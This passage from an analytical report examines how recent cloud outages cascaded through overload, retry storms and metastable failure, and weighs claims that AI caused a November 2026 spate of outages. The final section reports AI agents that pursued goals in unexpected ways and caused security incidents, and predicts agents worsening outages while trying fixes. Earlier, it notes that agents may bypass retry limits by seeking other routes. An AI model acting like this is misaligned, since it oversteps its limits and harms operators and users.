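The outage mostly stayed within Northern Virginia, but for about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region could not use a common type of login because a defect made Redshift check those logins through Northern Virginia. A dependency map based on the intended design would not have included that link.

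### An overload cascade

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 began in the gateway servers through which users reach Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook. The servers had contained a bug since an update in July. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) says that three conditions together triggered the bug: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to these gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Without the bug, the servers would have handled all three.

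The Australian technology magazine *Information Age* obtained the preliminary report. According to its article *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, which would give each remaining server about 16 percent more work. When servers stopped responding, an automatic system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed in the same way. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive, which would have left the rest with at least five times their usual load.

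Load moved between servers that all had the bug already, so the failure looked like contagion even though the bug itself did not spread. Microsoft divides its infrastructure into "capacity units" that should contain such a cascade, but a separate problem kept them from containing this one.

The failure spread across the gateway tier and then up to Exchange Online, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and other services. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that Teams and several other services recovered earlier because, unlike Exchange Online, they could move to different infrastructure. The incident lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026).

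The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) describes about 15 hours of scattered server failures before the collapse. This resembles the plateau that comes before a sudden collapse in models of interdependent networks, but rising traffic during the US morning is enough to explain the delay at Microsoft.

### Why systems stay down after the repair

AWS's DynamoDB database was working again by 2:25 am, but EC2 still could not launch new virtual servers. The system that manages EC2's physical servers keeps a temporary lease on each one, and many leases had expired while the database was down. The system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It lasted until engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines.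 All the leases were back by 5:28 am, three hours after the database had recovered.

In an outage that engineers call a *metastable failure*, traffic created by the failure keeps the system overloaded after the trigger is gone. That traffic often comes from a *retry storm*, in which many programs resend their failed requests at once.

A brief fault can cause a lasting overload when agents retry failed requests. Suppose a model service can answer 100 requests per second and normally receives 70, and agents try each request up to three times. Suppose also that when more than 100 requests arrive per second, the queue gets so long that every agent gives up before its answer comes. Once a fault triggers retries, the 70 new requests each second become 210 attempts, all of which fail. To end the overload, the operator has to hold new requests below about 33 per second, less than half the normal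 rate, until the queue clears.

Retries keep the service overloaded only if it also wastes work, such as by sending answers after the agent has given up. If it still gave 100 useful answers per second, it would outpace the 70 new requests and catch up. Real services probably waste only part of their work when overloaded, so they would get stuck under a narrower range of conditions than in this example.

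Between 33 and 100 new requests per second, the service can be either healthy or stuck, depending on what happened earlier. The superconducting grids described above behaved similarly, recovering at a lower temperature than the one at which they had failed.

A static model that removes nodes once cannot reproduce this delay, because in such a model the surviving nodes and their links fully determine what works. At 2:25 am the database was back and the physical servers had never stopped, so the model would predict an immediate recovery. It leaves out the queues, which delayed the actual recovery. The model of two interdependent networks and Motter and Lai's overload model cannot reproduce the delay either, since neither includes repairs.

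Recovery traffic caused problems in the other three outages too. In Google's largest regions, restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all read from. Google switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, but one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Service Control lacked *randomised exponential backoff*, which makes programs wait longer after each failure and partly randomises the wait so that they don't all retry at once. At Cloudflare, a backlog of logins and retries overloaded the customer dashboard shortly after engineers replaced the bad file.

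Microsoft's restarted servers failed again as soon as traffic reached them. This case is less clearly metastable because the bug was still there. Engineers eventually took large groups of servers out of service, sometimes more than half a region at a time, and fixed and restarted them before letting traffic return. Retries can also start an outage. Microsoft attributed an earlier disruption, in November 2024, to a change that caused "an influx of retry requests", as quoted by ThousandEyes.

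Agents could make retry storms harder to control. An agent that gets an error may try another way to reach the same goal, and a retry limit would not cover that attempt.

### Whether the steps match the tiers

In the table, "up" means towards the services that depend on the failed part.

| Outage | Kind of failure | Where it began | Direction | Steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Common cause, then overload | Authorisation service | Across all regions at once, then up | Regions failed together and recovered at different times |
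| AWS, October 2025 | Loss of a needed service, then overload | Database address | Up | Yes, along the chain of dependencies |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Common cause, then loss of a needed service | File used by the routing software | Across the whole network at once, then up | The network failed and recovered as a whole |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Overload cascade among servers with the same bug | Gateway servers | Across, then up | Scattered failures, then one collapse |

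Unlike Shekhtman and Havlin's network, none of the four systems broke into large parts that kept working separately. All four failures moved up the stack, as Xing and Lin expected, but load can also move down. When Google's authorisation service restarted, it overloaded the database below it. Such an overload gives a one-way dependency some of the two-way feedback that sudden collapse requires in the theory of interdependent networks.

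Cloud companies build nested groups, with data centres inside zones and zones inside regions. On 20 October 2026, a data centre in one of Google's London zones lost outside power. Google Cloud (2026) recorded problems with multiple services across the region for about six hours. That failure started in a low-level group and affected the level above, whereas staged breakup starts with the top-level links. ThousandEyes concludes from a Microsoft 365 disruption on 2 April 2026 that how far a failure reaches depends on what relies on the faulty part, not on where that part is.

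### The debate over AI's role in November 2026

Microsoft's outage was one of several within a week. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide the next day. The following Monday, customers had trouble using JPMorgan Chase's banking services, and United Airlines briefly delayed departures. Many people online blamed AI agents, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing.

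The stated causes were more ordinary. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that Chase blamed an internal software bug, United blamed a technology problem, and the FAA described a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and were a decades-old kind of cascading failure. Security technologist Bruce Schneier said people tend to see patterns in coincidences.

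The timing of the outages is consistent with coincidence. Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But it counted only three major outages over 30 days, compared with a typical five. One very large outage can produce a one-year high in complaints, and Exchange Online has about 450 million users. If major outages happen independently at that typical rate, about one week in nine would have three or more.

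AI may still have had an indirect role. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that US intelligence director Jay Clayton attributed the outages to companies patching security flaws on a much larger scale than before. AI models have found thousands of such flaws in recent months, leaving administrators less time to prepare each patch. Walker adds that engineers who use AI write code faster than reviewers can check it. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told her that companies are cutting out tests and safeguards.

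This explanation is plausible but hard to test with the published causes, because "a software bug" doesn't explain who or what wrote the code or why nobody caught the bug. Microsoft's bug dates from July, so a rush in November did not cause it. If faster patching is causing more outages, counts should rise over many months, though the 30-day count was below normal.

### What incident records leave out

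All four detailed reports describe failures that began in something many other services relied on. This is only weak evidence for Shekhtman and Havlin's assumption that bridging nodes fail first, because companies publish detailed reports mainly on their largest outages, and a failure is more likely to become large if it starts in such a place. If every agent in the 55-agent fleet is equally likely to crash, less than 2 percent of crashes happen to the orchestrator, but it is the only agent whose crash alone stops all the workers. Someone who saw records of only those full stops would wrongly conclude that orchestrators crash more often than workers.

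The same selection probably makes automation look more harmful than it is. AWS's health checks took working load balancers out of service, and Microsoft's traffic system sent users to servers that were about to fail. Such systems presumably prevent many more failures than they cause, but prevented failures rarely lead to a public report.

Incident reports also rarely include a dependency map, so outsiders cannot calculate how much damage a percolation model would have predicted. The AWS report names many affected services and explains some of the links between them, but it does not give the total number of services or identify all those that stayed up. Readers therefore cannot calculate the fraction of services that survived and compare it with the theory.

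Even the engineers involved find it difficult to tell spread from coincidence. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, went down during the outage. Some of the team took this as a sign of an attack, but the two failures were unrelated. An analyst who had only the times of the failures could easily have linked them by mistake. It is harder still to tell whether one failure caused another or both had the same cause, and the same difficulty arises when several agents make the same mistake.

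A provider's account of an outage can also change. Microsoft attributed the missing gateway capacity to an unrelated issue from the previous day in its preliminary report, and to planned maintenance in its final report. Data may also be missing for the worst part of an outage. Google's outage disabled the company's status system, which delayed its first public notice by about an hour. It also cut off the monitoring tools that some customers ran on Google Cloud.

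### Failures between agents

None of these outages involved one AI agent passing a fault to another. They are good evidence about the services a fleet of agents runs on but almost none about how faults spread between agents, and there is little public evidence on that question.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a case in which AI agents behaved unexpectedly, leading to security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hochstein describes agents pursuing their goals in ways a person would not, rather than errors spreading between agents.

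Hochstein predicts that companies will let agents respond to outages, and that the agents will one day cause a different kind of incident by trying to fix a problem they cannot solve and making it worse. People would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents were still making more. Simpler automation has already done something similar at AWS and Microsoft. If several agents responded to the same outage, each might also treat the effects of another's repair as a new fault, and a list of message links would not show this form of contagion.
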